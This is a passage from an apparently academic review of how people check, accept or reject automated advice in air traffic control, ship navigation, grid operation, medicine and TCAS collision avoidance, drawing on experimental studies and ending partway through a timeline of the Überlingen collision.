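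A fuller display can also lead people to check advice less themselves. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants in a similar vehicle task could verify the advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. With a fuller display, they used the calculator less and were no more accurate. When a wrong choice would cost more money, they checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice. They also took longer to decide when more money was at stake, but only with the sparser display.

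Loft and colleagues regard the reduction in time and checking as a benefit. That is true if the display gives people the same information as the calculator. If the display comes from the same faulty process as the advice, the calculator was the better safeguard, and an operator who no longer slows down for a risky decision is worse off. The students in the self-selection experiment had a similar financial incentive, but they did not choose the fuller display more often when the stakes were high.

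### Air traffic controllers and a map of possible turns

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested 11 experts, mostly instructors with an average of 15 years' operational experience, and 10 students near the end of their training. They worked in a simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

An algorithm generated many sets of trajectories to resolve conflicts between aircraft. It scored each set on how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how often they changed direction, then combined and altered the better sets. The controllers saw its final proposal in one of two forms.

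The researchers call the simpler form a "black box". It showed the original and new trajectories, the instructions to give and their order, and the minimum distance between the aircraft, such as 7.2 nautical miles. This would ordinarily count as a consequence display. It hid only how the algorithm had arrived at the proposal.

The other form, a heat map, showed the range of trajectories that the algorithm had tried. Green areas marked changes that kept the aircraft more than 7 miles apart, and red areas marked changes that didn't. A controller could see whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, or how long it could stay on a new heading. The experiment therefore compared a forecast for one proposal with forecasts for its alternatives, which provides little evidence about whether reasons are better than consequences.

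Cartocci and colleagues measured workload with electrodes on the scalp. Their index divides the strength of theta waves at the front of the head, which tends to rise with mental effort, by the strength of alpha waves further back, which tends to fall. Workload was lower with the heat map (p = .034), and the controllers were more willing to use it (p = .048). Both results are fragile because they come from 21 people and would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing four outcomes. Differences between people accounted for most of the variation in the workload index, and the choice of display accounted for less than 2%. Controllers did not expect the heat map to improve their work any more than the simpler display would (p = .62).

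In interviews, the experts preferred the simpler display because it gave them one clear solution and resembled tools they already used. They worried that the map could clutter the radar screen and hide important information. Students liked the map's visual clarity but were open to both displays. Controllers thought the map would be more useful for training and planning than for live traffic, and some wanted to call up the tools only when needed.

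The experts' preference is hard to reconcile with the questionnaire, in which the map's advantage did not differ detectably between experts and students. The sample of 11 experts may have been too small to reveal a difference, or the two methods may have measured different things. For example, a controller can enjoy using a map in a short simulation and still not want it on the screen during a busy shift.

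The lower workload is also ambiguous. The map may have made the proposal easier to evaluate, or the green area may have reassured controllers enough that they evaluated the proposal less. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure speed, accuracy or errors, which would help to distinguish these possibilities. They also do not report whether any of the proposals were wrong. The study shows something about how controllers react to the two displays, but not which one would help a controller stop a bad turn.

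The experts also criticized the advice itself, saying the algorithm did not fully capture their own strategies, such as sharing the delay among several flights. Neither display could fix that, though both would show a controller which aircraft had to turn. Controllers, especially students, said that a proposal that differed from their own plan could make them doubt it.

### The wider record

The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues, the broadest survey of this research, covers 17 experiments on transparency. In six of them, people responded to a machine's proposals. Three of these six found that more transparency helped people both to accept correct proposals and to reject wrong ones. None found a change in workload. Response times rose in one experiment, fell in two and stayed the same in another. An air traffic control experiment found fewer losses of separation, while airline pilots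 in another experiment did less to verify the plans they received.

The review found no experiment in which transparency made decisions less accurate, but some results are less favourable. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and others in which participants with more transparency rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling good advice from bad. It is unclear why this result differs so much from those of later experiments on similar tasks. Bhaskara (2017) had concluded from earlier work that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

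Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear control-room experiments, which the review covers, show that the form of the information matters to professionals. Licensed operators responded faster to problems and found the task less complex when information about automatic activity appeared next to the equipment it concerned. In a later experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant, and operators detected fewer plant deviations when separate displays showed what the agent was doing. Watching the agent may have drawn their attention away from the process it was controlling.

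Researchers also disagree about what the highest level of transparency should contain. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Barnes and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a base with several uncrewed vehicles. One display showed basic information such as the proposed routes, the next added the machine's reasoning, and the fullest added the uncertainties in the plan. Participants performed better with the fuller displays but took longer. In the 2025 vehicle experiment, however, the fullest display saved time over the medium one. People have more to think about when a display adds an uncertainty, such as fog of unknown density, than when it adds a symbol that confirms a calculation and so reduces their work.

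Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used people who were not experts in the task. Later studies have also used professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, studies of experts have generally also found that transparency improves performance, but many of those experts were supervising or monitoring a machine rather than accepting or rejecting its proposals.

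### The missing condition

In all 17 experiments in the review, each display contained everything in the previous one plus something new. This makes sense if designers want to know how much to show, but it is a poor way to compare reasons with consequences, as a table of the possible displays makes clear.

| | No predicted consequences | Predicted consequences |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | Recommendation only | Recommendation and forecast |
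| Reasons | Recommendation and reasons | Recommendation, reasons and forecast |

Experiments that add reasons and then predicted consequences never show the consequences without the reasons. They can measure what the predictions add for someone who already has the reasons, but not what the predictions do alone, so they can't test Chen and colleagues' suggestion. Experiments that add both at once don't test either one alone.

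Filling in all four cells would not be enough if the displays also differed in length and format. Cartocci's heat map contained more information than the simpler display, used different colours and covered more of the screen. If people work faster with a picture of the consequences than with a paragraph of reasons, the cause may be the format rather than the information. Experimenters could address this by presenting both kinds of information as short text in one version of the experiment and as graphics in another, with similar reading times.

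The choice of errors to include in the AI's recommendations could determine whether reasons or predicted consequences do better in an experiment. In the controller's case, reasons would reveal out-of-date information about the military area, and a good forecast would reveal a turn towards a third aircraft, but old wind data might go unnoticed with either. A fair test needs to include all three kinds of error, in proportions similar to those the real system would produce, and report the results for each kind separately.

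The only errors in the vehicle task are of the kind that its fullest display reveals best. Its "projected effects" are sums that participants can check completely against the map. No vehicle ever sets off, so nothing unexpected can happen on the way, and the correct answer depends on the same numbers that everyone can see. In a control room, a correctly calculated forecast can still turn out to be wrong. Participants in the vehicle task also learned the right answer after every mission, which may have taught them where to look. Gegoff and colleagues name this feedback as a limitation because operators in the field may not get it immediately, or at all.

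An experiment on time pressure would also need at least two deadlines. Ideally, the system would keep changing while the operator thinks, so that saving four seconds of reading would leave the operator more ways to act as well as shorten the measured time.

The hardest requirement to meet is having enough participants and enough wrong advice. In the confidence experiment, the share of wrong advice that each person rejected had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment that shows two displays to separate groups would need about 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement, and about 250 per group for a five-point improvement. Researchers could recruit that many students, but Cartocci and colleagues had only 11 experts.

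If every operator used all four displays, about 34 people might be enough to detect a ten-point difference between two of them, assuming that a person's scores with different displays correlate at 0.5. But practice with one display can change how someone uses the next. If the machine is right 80% of the time, each operator would also have to judge 50 recommendations per display to see ten wrong ones. That makes 200 for all four displays, or 400 with two deadlines. Students can get through 200 vehicle missions in about two hours, but a realistic air traffic conflict may take several minutes. Researchers could shorten the experiment by making the machine wrong more often, but then the operators would be more suspicious than they are at work.

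## Comparing the advice with the operator's own plan and with other options

Besides following the software's reasons or studying the predicted consequences, a controller can judge a recommendation by comparing it with their own plan. A controller who already intends to turn the first aircraft right can quickly see whether the software recommends the same turn, because they have already done most of the thinking. A controller who was busy elsewhere when the alert appeared, and so has no plan, can compare the recommendation only with whatever other options the software shows.

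### What agreement is worth

Suppose each of 100 conflicts has two possible solutions, only one of them right. The software recommends the right one in 90 conflicts, and the controller's own first plan is right in 80. If their mistakes are independent, the cases divide as follows.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's plan agrees | 72 | 2 |
| Controller's plan differs | 18 | 8 |

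The advice is right in 72 of 74 cases (97%) when it matches the controller's own plan, but in only 18 of 26 (69%) when it differs. The controller can therefore see at a glance which advice most needs checking.

This calculation assumes that the controller and the software make their errors independently. If both rely on the same old wind data, the controller might share eight of the software's ten errors instead of two. They would then agree in 86 of 100 cases, and the advice would be right in 78 of those, or 91%, barely better than the 90% the controller could expect without comparing. If the software has learned to copy the controller, they always agree, and the advice is right only as often as the controller, 80% of the time. The controller probably finds agreement equally reassuring in all three situations.

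Real conflicts usually have more than two solutions, and several of them are safe. Two independent planners are therefore less likely to choose the same wrong solution, but a difference between their choices is also less worrying, because both may be safe.

### Controllers shown their own past solutions

Air traffic controllers favour advice that resembles their own solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested this by deceiving 16 controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes the experiment in detail. The controllers first solved a series of conflicts by hand. About three weeks later they met the same traffic again, now with a decision aid. The experimenters had rotated the airspace and renamed the waypoints so that nobody would recognise the traffic.

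The aid's recommendations came from human controllers rather than an algorithm. Half were replays of the controller's own earlier solution to a conflict, and the other half were a colleague's different but workable solution to the same conflict. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, in a simulation that ran at four times normal speed. They said afterwards they had not recognised their own solutions.

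| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

Since all the advice was safe, the 18-point difference shows that controllers preferred one safe solution over another. It doesn't measure whether they could tell good advice from bad. Half of the recommendations used management by veto and half used management by consent, which made no detectable difference because controllers seldom let the 15 seconds run out.

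More surprisingly, controllers rejected 64 of 256 solutions that had been their own. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, each solve one conflict four times (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*). Ten were consistent in all four attempts by at least one of four definitions, such as always moving only one aircraft, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. In a later analysis, Westin found that controllers were consistent about broad strategy, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other, but not about the direction of a turn or the exact heading. A controller's solution from last month may therefore not match what the same controller wants to do today.

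A dislike of machines seems a weaker explanation. Five experienced controllers said in questionnaires that they preferred advice from a colleague, but in the simulation they treated advice labelled as coming from a colleague much like advice labelled as automated. With only five participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The preference for matching advice is also less certain than the first experiment suggests. In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, nine trainees accepted matching solutions more often, by about as much as in earlier work, but the effect was not significant.

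### When agreement replaces checking

The Shannon controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suspects "premature closure", in which people under time pressure settle on an answer before they finish evaluating it. The controllers responded fastest, in 4.5 seconds on average, when traffic was busy and the advice was their own solution. This did no harm in the experiment because none of the advice was bad, but in a real control room controllers would be least likely to catch an error under these conditions.

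Westin also warns that a personalised system could raise trust and acceptance regardless of how reliable it is. Such a system would also reproduce the operator's blind spots. If a controller tends to forget traffic from the south, advice modelled on that controller's habits will leave it out too, and will still look right to the controller.

Westin sees matching mainly as a way to get controllers to accept a new tool while it is being introduced. That may be worthwhile, because controllers who refuse a tool get no benefit from it. But software that plans independently is better for catching errors. Its disadvantage is that the controller has to resolve disagreements, which would arise in 26 of every 100 cases in the example above. The software would be right in 18 of those 26.

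### Personal, group and optimised advice

The MAHALO project tested the same idea with machine learning instead of replays. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand and later received three kinds of advice. Personal advice imitated the individual controller. Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimised advice came from a program that ignored controllers' preferences and aimed for safe separation with little deviation from the planned route.

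The researchers combined each of these with three displays. The simplest showed a line for the new heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third also added a short text giving the reason for the advice and the intended separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts.

The effects of matching were inconsistent. In one Swedish conflict, controllers generally accepted the personal and group advice as given but often altered the optimised advice. In one Italian conflict, controllers changed the optimised advice less than the personal advice, altering the planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles compared with 1.62. Response times differed reliably in only one of the four conflicts, where Swedish controllers answered personal advice faster than group advice. The paper reports significance tests for acceptance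 rather than percentages, so its results cannot be compared directly with the 75% and 57% at Shannon.

These results are weaker evidence against matching than they appear. The researchers had too little data to train a stable model of each controller, so they built the personal advice from patterns in six repetitions of each conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. In the Italian conflict where the results favoured optimised advice, controllers rated that advice, not the personal advice, as closer to their own solution, so they still preferred the advice that looked more familiar.

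The fuller displays had no overall effect on how controllers responded, but they did seem to help controllers notice when the advice clashed with their own habits. In the other Italian conflict, with the fullest display, controllers whose usual separation was close to the optimised target typically kept that target. The rest changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. Westin and colleagues conclude that a display should aim for understanding, which may make controllers less likely to accept the advice. That seems right, although these controllers had found a difference in preference rather than an error, since both groups kept the aircraft safely apart. The pattern also needs to be replicated, because the study made many comparisons among few people.

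### A route already on the screen

A computer's proposal can change what the operator looks at if it arrives before the operator has a plan. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather. Ten sketched routes on a map, and the computer filled in fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for a route. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as the case appeared.

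In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and all 30 pilots went north of it. The computer's route passed close to the storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get a computer-generated route, 18 chose it. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose the same one, and six stayed further north. Four of those ten worked out routes both north and south of the storm, which none of the other 20 did.

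The think-aloud recordings suggest why. Pilots who sketched had to choose one leg at a time, and at a certain point they had to zoom in on the map to do so. They then saw how near the next leg came to the forecast storm, and some began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. Layton and colleagues object to calling this over-reliance because that term leaves out how the design steered the pilots' attention. Half of those 20 pilots had to request the route themselves, so the narrowing does not depend on the advice being unsolicited.

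Sketching could also lead to worse routes. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south of a storm, compared with one of the other 20. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer because of headwinds, and three of the pilots who sketched had never looked at the winds. In the first case, all the chosen routes were reasonable, so the computer's proposal narrowed the search without making the result worse. The two cases don't show whether pilots or the computer planned better, but they do show that operators who form their own plan by looking at the machine's learn little from comparing the two.

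### One manoeuvre against another

The system can also supply the alternative by giving a contrastive explanation, which says why it chose one action instead of another. This is often what people mean when they ask why. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for ships' officers supervising an automatic collision-avoidance system.

The system tries many combinations of course and speed, predicts where each would take the ship, and adds up costs for collision risk, breaches of the navigation rules, departures from the planned course and speed, and so on. If T is the set of candidate manoeuvres and f is one of the costs, the system proposes

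$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau \in T} \sum_f f(\tau)$$

To find an alternative, the software keeps only the candidates with a certain characteristic, such as a turn to port, and picks the cheapest of those, τ′. It then looks for the cost on which the proposal beats the alternative by the most:

$$f_{\text{exp}} = \arg\max_f\,[\,f(\tau') - f(\tau^*)\,]$$

Finally, it converts that cost into terms an officer can understand, such as the distance at closest approach or the number of the rule involved. It makes the same comparison with the ship's original route.

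For the controller's three options in the earlier reward breakdown, this method would give two reasons for the right turn: it avoids the military area, unlike the left turn, and it causes less delay and uses less fuel than the climb. Both reasons are true and quick to read. But the explanation would omit that the climb scored better on separation (−4 against −10), because the method only reports objectives on which the proposed option scores better. The explanation helps operators understand the machine's choice, but they would have to look elsewhere on the screen for a reason to refuse it.

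The software produces its explanation before the manoeuvre is due, which gives the officer time to read it. It moves the simulated ship and its neighbours forward by five seconds, runs the planner again, and repeats this until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed, or until the prediction extends too far ahead to be reliable. The explanation therefore depends on a forecast of what the planner will propose. If another ship turns in the meantime, the officer may have studied a proposal that no longer applies. In the tests, the other ships held a straight course and the system had their exact positions.

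Four experienced officers each watched four recorded encounters and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre. They found the explanations useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their ratings suggested that the explanations could slow them down. One officer reported paying little attention to the explanations in the simplest encounter because the plotted path was enough. Another thought the explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved.

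The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in an encounter with two oncoming ships, where the officers wanted to contact the other vessels and take an alternative that broke a navigation rule. The planner could not negotiate by radio, so the officers' own plans included an option it could not consider. This is a good reason to keep the operator's plan in the comparison. The researchers picked the alternatives for this study, but three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. The experiment can't show whether the explanations improved the decisions, because every officer received them and the study did not define correct answers. The officers could also pause and rewind the video.

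### Evidence for and against several options

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, which he called "evaluative AI". The machine gives evidence for and against each of several options and leaves the decision to the person, instead of recommending one action and defending it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) places this among approaches that help people test their own hypotheses. Supporters hope evaluative AI will reduce over-reliance by leaving people in charge of the reasoning.

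Such a display would show the controller the climb's better separation next to its extra delay, along with the pros and cons of each turn. This would correct the one-sidedness of the contrastive explanation. But the controller would have to read about three options instead of one, and old wind data would still distort the entries for all three.

GridOptions, the tool already in use in a grid control room, looks up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines and offers operators a range of strategies for relieving them. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, evaluated it at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, with all eight senior operators who use it. An operator first looks at what will happen under the default strategy, including which lines will overload, then adds the tool's alternatives to the same table and compares them.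 The operator then opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to move.

The eight operators averaged 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. Four completed all 11 steps of a guided exercise without help, and the other four needed help with some steps. Three operators later worked through some tasks freely and reported almost no workload, but the researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the exercise.

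These figures are encouraging for a tool in a real control room, and the study included every user. But the figure of 90 measures whether operators could work the software, not whether they chose good strategies. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that no test included poor advice or a stressful situation. Without poor advice, the evaluation couldn't show whether operators would notice when the machine is wrong, which is the main promise of evaluative AI.

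### Support that starts before the emergency

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 airline pilots in a simulator to decide where to land when they could not continue to their destination. All of them had a map and a table of nearby airports with weather, runways and fuel. Eight pilots had only that. A second group also got up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. A third group got no recommendations but had "continuous support", which highlighted possible problems at each airport during both normal flight and the emergency. The fourth group had continuous support followed by recommendations.

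In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The system, which did not account for traffic, recommended Hanover. This looked sensible, but every other aircraft bound for Hamburg would be heading there too. The experimenters counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the extra traffic.

| Support | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Table and map only | 1 of 8 |
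| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI support was significant (one-sided p = .02). With eight pilots in each group, the data can't establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations, though the results point in that direction. Continuous support also gave a mild form of advice by highlighting problems. It marked slightly wet runways in red at some of the better airports, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways fine.

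The pilots were not short of time in this scenario, so time pressure can't explain their over-reliance. In his dissertation, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) attributes it to backward reasoning, in which a recommendation makes the pilot start from an answer and look for something wrong with it. Continuous support lets the pilot reason forward from the situation to a plan. In the group with recommendations only, only two pilots thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who had first set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

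Preparation may also have affected speed. In another scenario a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and almost every pilot in every group chose Casablanca. Pilots with both kinds of support decided about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = .073). Many of the pilots with both had already picked out Casablanca during normal flight in case of an emergency, so the recommendation simply confirmed their choice, while the others had to check it from scratch. This is the favourable case from the start of the section, in which the operator's independent plan agrees with the machine's, although here the highlights had probably influenced the plan.

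The advantage disappeared when the pilots faced an emergency they had not prepared for. Most had planned for a quick landing, which did not help when Hamburg closed. When an engine failed, they spent several minutes dealing with it, and by then the aircraft had flown farther. All three kinds of AI support still saved about 85 to 119 seconds there compared with the table and map alone.

Pilots in Zhang's earlier interviews said that they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also did not want to question each recommendation, because that would burden them more than it helped. Most research on calibration assumes that operators will question each one. Zhang proposes supporting the pilot's whole decision process and presenting the recommendation late, when the pilot has something to compare it with.

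### Whether the comparison costs too much time

An operator with a deadline may not be able to wait for a late recommendation. The best test of this comes from emergency medicine, which is not a control setting but also involves experts, short deadlines and serious consequences. Mastrianni and colleagues had 35 clinicians trained in trauma care listen to spoken reports on 12 injured children, based on real cases, and decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The reports lasted a minute and a half on average, and the clinicians had another 30 seconds to finish answering.

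In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a display collected the important findings as they came in. In the rest, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end of the report. The recommendations were right 75% of the time.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | p |
|---|---|---|
| Findings only, against no AI support | 1.26 | .33 |
| Findings and recommendation, against no AI support | 1.80 | .01 |
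| Findings and recommendation, against findings only | 1.44 | .15 |

With an odds ratio of 1.80, a clinician who is right 56% of the time would be right about 70% of the time. Neither kind of support made the clinicians slower. Comparing one's own judgement with a recommendation therefore appears to improve decisions without a drawback.

The recommendation added no time partly because many clinicians did not wait for it. They often answered while the report was still running, and in 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next patient before it appeared. The recommendation also may not account for the whole improvement, since final answers that clinicians chose before it appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 56% for equally early answers without AI support. It is also unclear from the third row of the table whether the recommendation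 added anything to the collected findings.

Having a first answer gave the clinicians some protection from bad advice. In the 71 decisions where they stayed long enough to see a wrong recommendation, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice and abandoned a wrong answer only once. This tendency to keep their first answer also limited the benefit of right recommendations.

The clinicians worked from recordings of patients, so a delay did not make the situation harder to handle, as it would in a control room. Continuous support avoids some of that delay by helping the operator before an alarm sounds. This suits a pilot with hours of quiet cruising better than an air traffic controller who has been busy with traffic all morning.

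## Advice that must be followed within seconds

Preparation helps little in an emergency that lasts less than half a minute. If the controller's two airliners are still converging after every deadline on the ground has passed, the last defence is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on board the aircraft. It tells each crew to climb, descend or level off, and aviation rules require the crew to obey without first working out whether the command is right.

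TCAS II, the type that airliners carry, applies fixed rules that engineers wrote and uses no machine learning. It is still the clearest example of a machine recommendation that people have almost no time to check.

### A warning and then a command

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates their distance and altitude from the replies, and divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until closest approach. Two airliners flying straight at each other at 480 knots close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they are still more than 9 nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they meet.

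EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a European air traffic manual, describes two stages of alert from an airborne collision avoidance system. The first, a traffic advisory, typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic", and the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare, but must not manoeuvre. If the threat remains, a resolution advisory follows, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. A voice gives a command such as "Climb, climb", and an instrument shows which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to go up and the other down.

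A pilot should start to respond to a TCAS command within five seconds. TCAS recalculates every second, and if it strengthens or reverses the command, the pilot has two and a half seconds to respond.

A rough calculation shows how much height a pilot would give up by checking a climb command before following it. Suppose a level aircraft receives the command 35 seconds before the closest approach. The pilot reacts after five seconds, needs about three more to reach the standard climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, and gains about 710 feet by the time the aircraft pass. Each extra second of checking reduces that gain by 25 feet. With only 15 seconds' warning, the same response gains about 210 feet, and five extra seconds of checking would reduce that to about 85.

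The crew also have a traffic display to help them find the other aircraft by eye. It shows present positions rather than predicted ones. The bearing can be wrong by up to 30 degrees, some aircraft may be missing, and many displays show neither a track history nor the other aircraft's identity. The display also does not show the controller's instructions to the other pilot. EUROCONTROL therefore forbids manoeuvres based on this display alone.

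### Moving the check to certification and training

In the model of checking used earlier, operators who check for only a few seconds find few errors, and the delay does a lot of harm. Aviation authorities responded by evaluating the advice in advance. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, developers ran millions of simulated encounters. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours of scheduled service with its displays hidden from the pilots, while observers monitored it. The pilots could not see the commands and act on them until a second trial in 1987.

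Safety studies summarise the benefit as a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{risk of collision with the system}}{\text{risk of collision without it}}$$

EUROCONTROL reports a risk ratio of 4.9% for the current TCAS II logic, a roughly twentyfold reduction in risk. The figure comes from models and excludes tracking faults. The remaining risk includes collisions that the system fails to prevent and some that it causes, so pilots are told to comply even though a command can be wrong.

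The requirement that pilots follow these commands rests on a judgement that they would do worse if they chose which ones to obey. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 commands are wrong. A pilot who spots half of the wrong commands but also refuses 5% of the right ones avoids 10 bad manoeuvres and rejects 49 good ones.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, reaches its commands differently. Its developers described how aircraft are likely to move, assigned costs to collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals, and used an optimisation method called dynamic programming to calculate the cost of each action in each situation. The results are stored in a table that the aircraft carries. In simplified form, the system chooses

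$$a^* = \arg\min_a \left[\sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a) + K(a)\right]$$

where b(s) is the probability that the aircraft are in situation s, C(s,a) is the stored cost of action a in that situation, and K(a) covers current conditions such as height above the ground. The table doesn't change in flight, so authorities can test it in advance, as they did the older rules.

In simulations covering 12 million flight hours, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, issued 638 resolution advisories, compared with 1,624 for TCAS II. It also lowered the risk ratio to between 3.7% and 4.2%, but did slightly worse in some types of encounter. A regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) allows either system on larger turbine aeroplanes. The expected pilot response is the same for both.

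### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined 1,176 resolution advisories using a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace. They scored the responses with a strict method, based on whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, and a lenient one, which allowed for a five-second reaction and the time an aircraft needs to stop descending before it can climb.

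| | Followed after 8 seconds | Followed after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict method | 38% | 55% |
| Lenient method | 55% | 54% |

Under the lenient method, another 31% of pilots were moving in the right direction after eight seconds, but too weakly. About 86% were therefore at least partly following the system's command, which is much better than the headline figures. The strict method classified 34% of responses as being in the opposite direction, but Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that it overcounts these. Pilots did worst with commands to climb or descend, correctly following no more than a third of them by either method at any time measured.

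The study didn't investigate why pilots deviated, and radar data can't show the reasons. EUROCONTROL's guide lists the main causes as misreading or mishearing the command, giving priority to the controller's instruction, and avoiding the other aircraft by sight or by the pilot's own judgement. Some pilots responded to an older command, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", by increasing their rate of climb or descent, although the command always meant reducing it. It has been replaced by "Level off, level off".

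Pilots also have a good reason to doubt some commands. TCAS doesn't take account of what the crew have entered into the autopilot. If one aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned level and another is approaching the level above, the system may predict a collision even though both are about to level off. In Europe, controllers' separation standards are still met when more than two-thirds of resolution advisories are issued. The pilot therefore has information that the system lacks, which in earlier sections was the best reason to keep a person in the decision. But the pilot doesn't know whether the other crew will level off as planned, and nobody can reliably identify an unnecessary command until afterwards. Airbus has dealt with part of the problem by adding a function that slows the approach to the assigned level after a traffic advisory, which makes a command less likely.

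Pilots also get little practice. Airline data in the guide suggest about one resolution advisory per 3,000 short- and medium-haul flights, so a pilot who flies 600 a year would get one roughly every five years. Traffic advisories are about 215 times as common, but almost none are followed by a resolution advisory.

Most deviations from resolution advisories do no visible harm because most of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, but the exceptions are serious. When EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 losses of separation in European en-route airspace in 2015, seven were in the most severe class, and in two of those a crew had failed to follow a resolution advisory.

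### When the display seems to contradict the command

A pilot who checks the traffic display to see whether a command makes sense is using it as a consequence display, and may therefore reject a correct command. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, studied this in simulated landings in cloud, with two aircraft descending side by side towards neighbouring runways. An earlier evaluation of alerting systems had found that pilots did not conform to the commands in over 40% of cases, and that this reduced protection against collisions.

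In the first of two studies, *Pilot non-conformance to alerting system commands* compared people's decisions with those of typical collision avoidance systems. The two differed in when to raise an alert and which manoeuvre to choose. Participants seemed to judge the danger by whether the neighbouring aircraft had strayed into the strip of airspace between the two approach paths. That is easy to see on a screen, but it is a less effective basis for an alert than the engineers' criteria. A command based on those criteria can therefore come while the display still looks safe.

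In the second study, participants agreed with the automatic alerts more often when the display matched the basis for the alert. They indicated their judgements with buttons while the aircraft followed a fixed path, so the study measured agreement and doesn't show how they would use the controls in an emergency. Pritchett (1998) concludes in *Pilot Situation Awareness and Alerting System Commands* that the expected safety gains are lost if the display and the command appear to conflict.

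Later work gives less support for redesigning the display. In the simulator runs in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect, but a training programme worked. Perhaps a display that matches the alert persuades pilots that the alert is justified without making them fly the manoeuvre more precisely.

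An independent display can reveal an error shared by the advice and its accompanying forecast, which is useful when the operator has minutes to check. But a pilot with five seconds can't find out whether the display or the command is wrong, and may follow a less accurate display over a more accurate command. Making the display match the command removes the apparent conflict but also prevents the display from exposing a fault in the system.

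### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger Tupolev 154 and a cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same altitude over southern Germany. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
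| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to increase its climb |

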